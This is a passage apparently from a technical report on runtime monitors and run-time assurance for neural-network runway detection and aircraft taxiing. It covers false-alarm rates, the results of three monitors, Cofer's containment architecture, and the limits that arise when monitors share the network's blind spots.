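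| Good images rejected (F) | Bad images detected (D) | Real alarms if 1 image in 10 is bad | Real alarms if 1 in 1,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 49% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 86% | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 97% | 21% |

In the middle row, one image in 1,000 is bad, so 100,000 images include 100 bad ones. The monitor catches 56 of these and misses 44. It also rejects 999 of the 99,900 good images, so only 56 of its 1,055 alarms are correct.

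At F = 1%, an approach of 800 images would have about eight false alarms. Developers could require five alarms in a row before the system reacts. But unusual markings at one airport could set off long runs of false alarms, and the crew could then lose the system on every approach there.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* reports test results for three monitors on the runway detector. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images, which showed 79 runways absent from training. One input monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, and the other checked the four image properties. The internal monitor recorded the range of values in one of the network's last layers during correct detections, and rejected anything outside that range. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

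| Monitor | Wrong and rejected (share of all images) | Right but rejected (share of all images) | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

The internal monitor did best here, catching about as many errors as either input monitor with less than half the false alarms. The three monitors caught partly different errors, which is a reason to combine them, but the combination still missed more than half of the errors and wrongly rejected nearly a third of all images. The paper concludes that this level of availability is insufficient for safety-critical use. If these rates held but the model erred on only one image in 1,000, about one alarm in 800 would flag an actual error.

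### Containing the network instead of explaining it

Some engineers would leave the network unexplained and put it inside a system that keeps its mistakes from doing harm. When a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, a trusted fallback takes over. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents a design of this kind from Collins Aerospace for a taxiing aircraft. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images, and three monitors estimate the same distance in other ways:

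- **Satellite navigation:** the preferred monitor, which adds up measured velocity over time.
- **Conventional image processing:** a program that looks for the centreline's edges, for use when satellite navigation is missing or less accurate.
- **Inertial sensors:** a calculation from measured acceleration, for use when neither of the others is available.

A selector picks the monitor with the most confident estimate, and a contingency manager commands the aircraft to keep its normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some needless stops on a runway. The designers generated both components from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct.

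To provoke failures, the team used a badly trained network, which had learned only from morning images, in a demonstration at four in the afternoon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened to maintain safety, and did so again at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images.

This approach has an advantage over every kind of evidence about features because it does not require anyone to know the cause of an error. The nuisance cue here was the time of day, but the monitors would have reacted the same way to a shadow, a side marking or a cue nobody had imagined, as long as it pushed the aircraft too far from the centreline. Because people write the monitors from requirements, developers can also apply conventional software assurance to them, which an authority might reasonably prefer to an argument about 512 atoms.

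Containment is harder during landing because an aircraft on approach can't stop as it could on a taxiway. It has to climb away and try again, which requires enough height and time. At 70 metres per second, the last 280 m before the threshold take four seconds. The fallback also needs its own reliable position. Inertial sensors can supply one only briefly, because an uncorrected acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² grows into a position error of 0.5 m after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute.

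The accuracy of the independent source limits which errors the monitor can catch. Satellite navigation accurate to 50 m would expose a 270 m error along the approach, but it could miss a 30 m sideways error, which is enough to put the aircraft off the edge of many runways. If the source were accurate enough to catch that too, the aircraft would need the network less. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component.

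### When the monitor shares the network's blind spots

Containment also depends on the monitor's errors being independent of the network's. The conventional image processing is the most likely of Cofer's three monitors to share the network's errors, since it uses the same kind of image and might also follow a painted line at the side of the runway.

The out-of-model-scope monitor is even more exposed because it receives the network's own embeddings, weighted by the patches the network selects. If the network gives a taxiway's edges nearly the same embedding as a runway's, the head will place the corners on the taxiway. The monitor will then find that the atoms for edges are active in those same patches and report high confidence.

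Results on corrupted images support this concern. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches*, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images under the heaviest random noise. The internal monitor caught only about 6% of those errors. The monitor of image properties caught all of them, but by rejecting every image, including the 18% that the detector had read correctly. In the thickest fog, the internal monitor caught 27% of the errors. The paper attributes this weakness to the monitor's close ties to the network, since a disturbance can disrupt both. It recommends filtering out obviously abnormal images first and using the internal monitor on the rest.

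That monitor used ranges of values instead of atoms, so the percentages do not apply to the Stanford design. The developers could use images they already have to measure how often the Stanford monitor misses a misread runway. The test set includes pictures in which the runway is in frame but the predicted corners are far from the true ones. The developers could set the monitor's threshold to keep 99% of the accurate predictions, then count how many of these pictures it rejects. They could repeat the count on rendered approaches with haze, low sun and parallel taxiways, where the network and its monitor are most likely to fail together.
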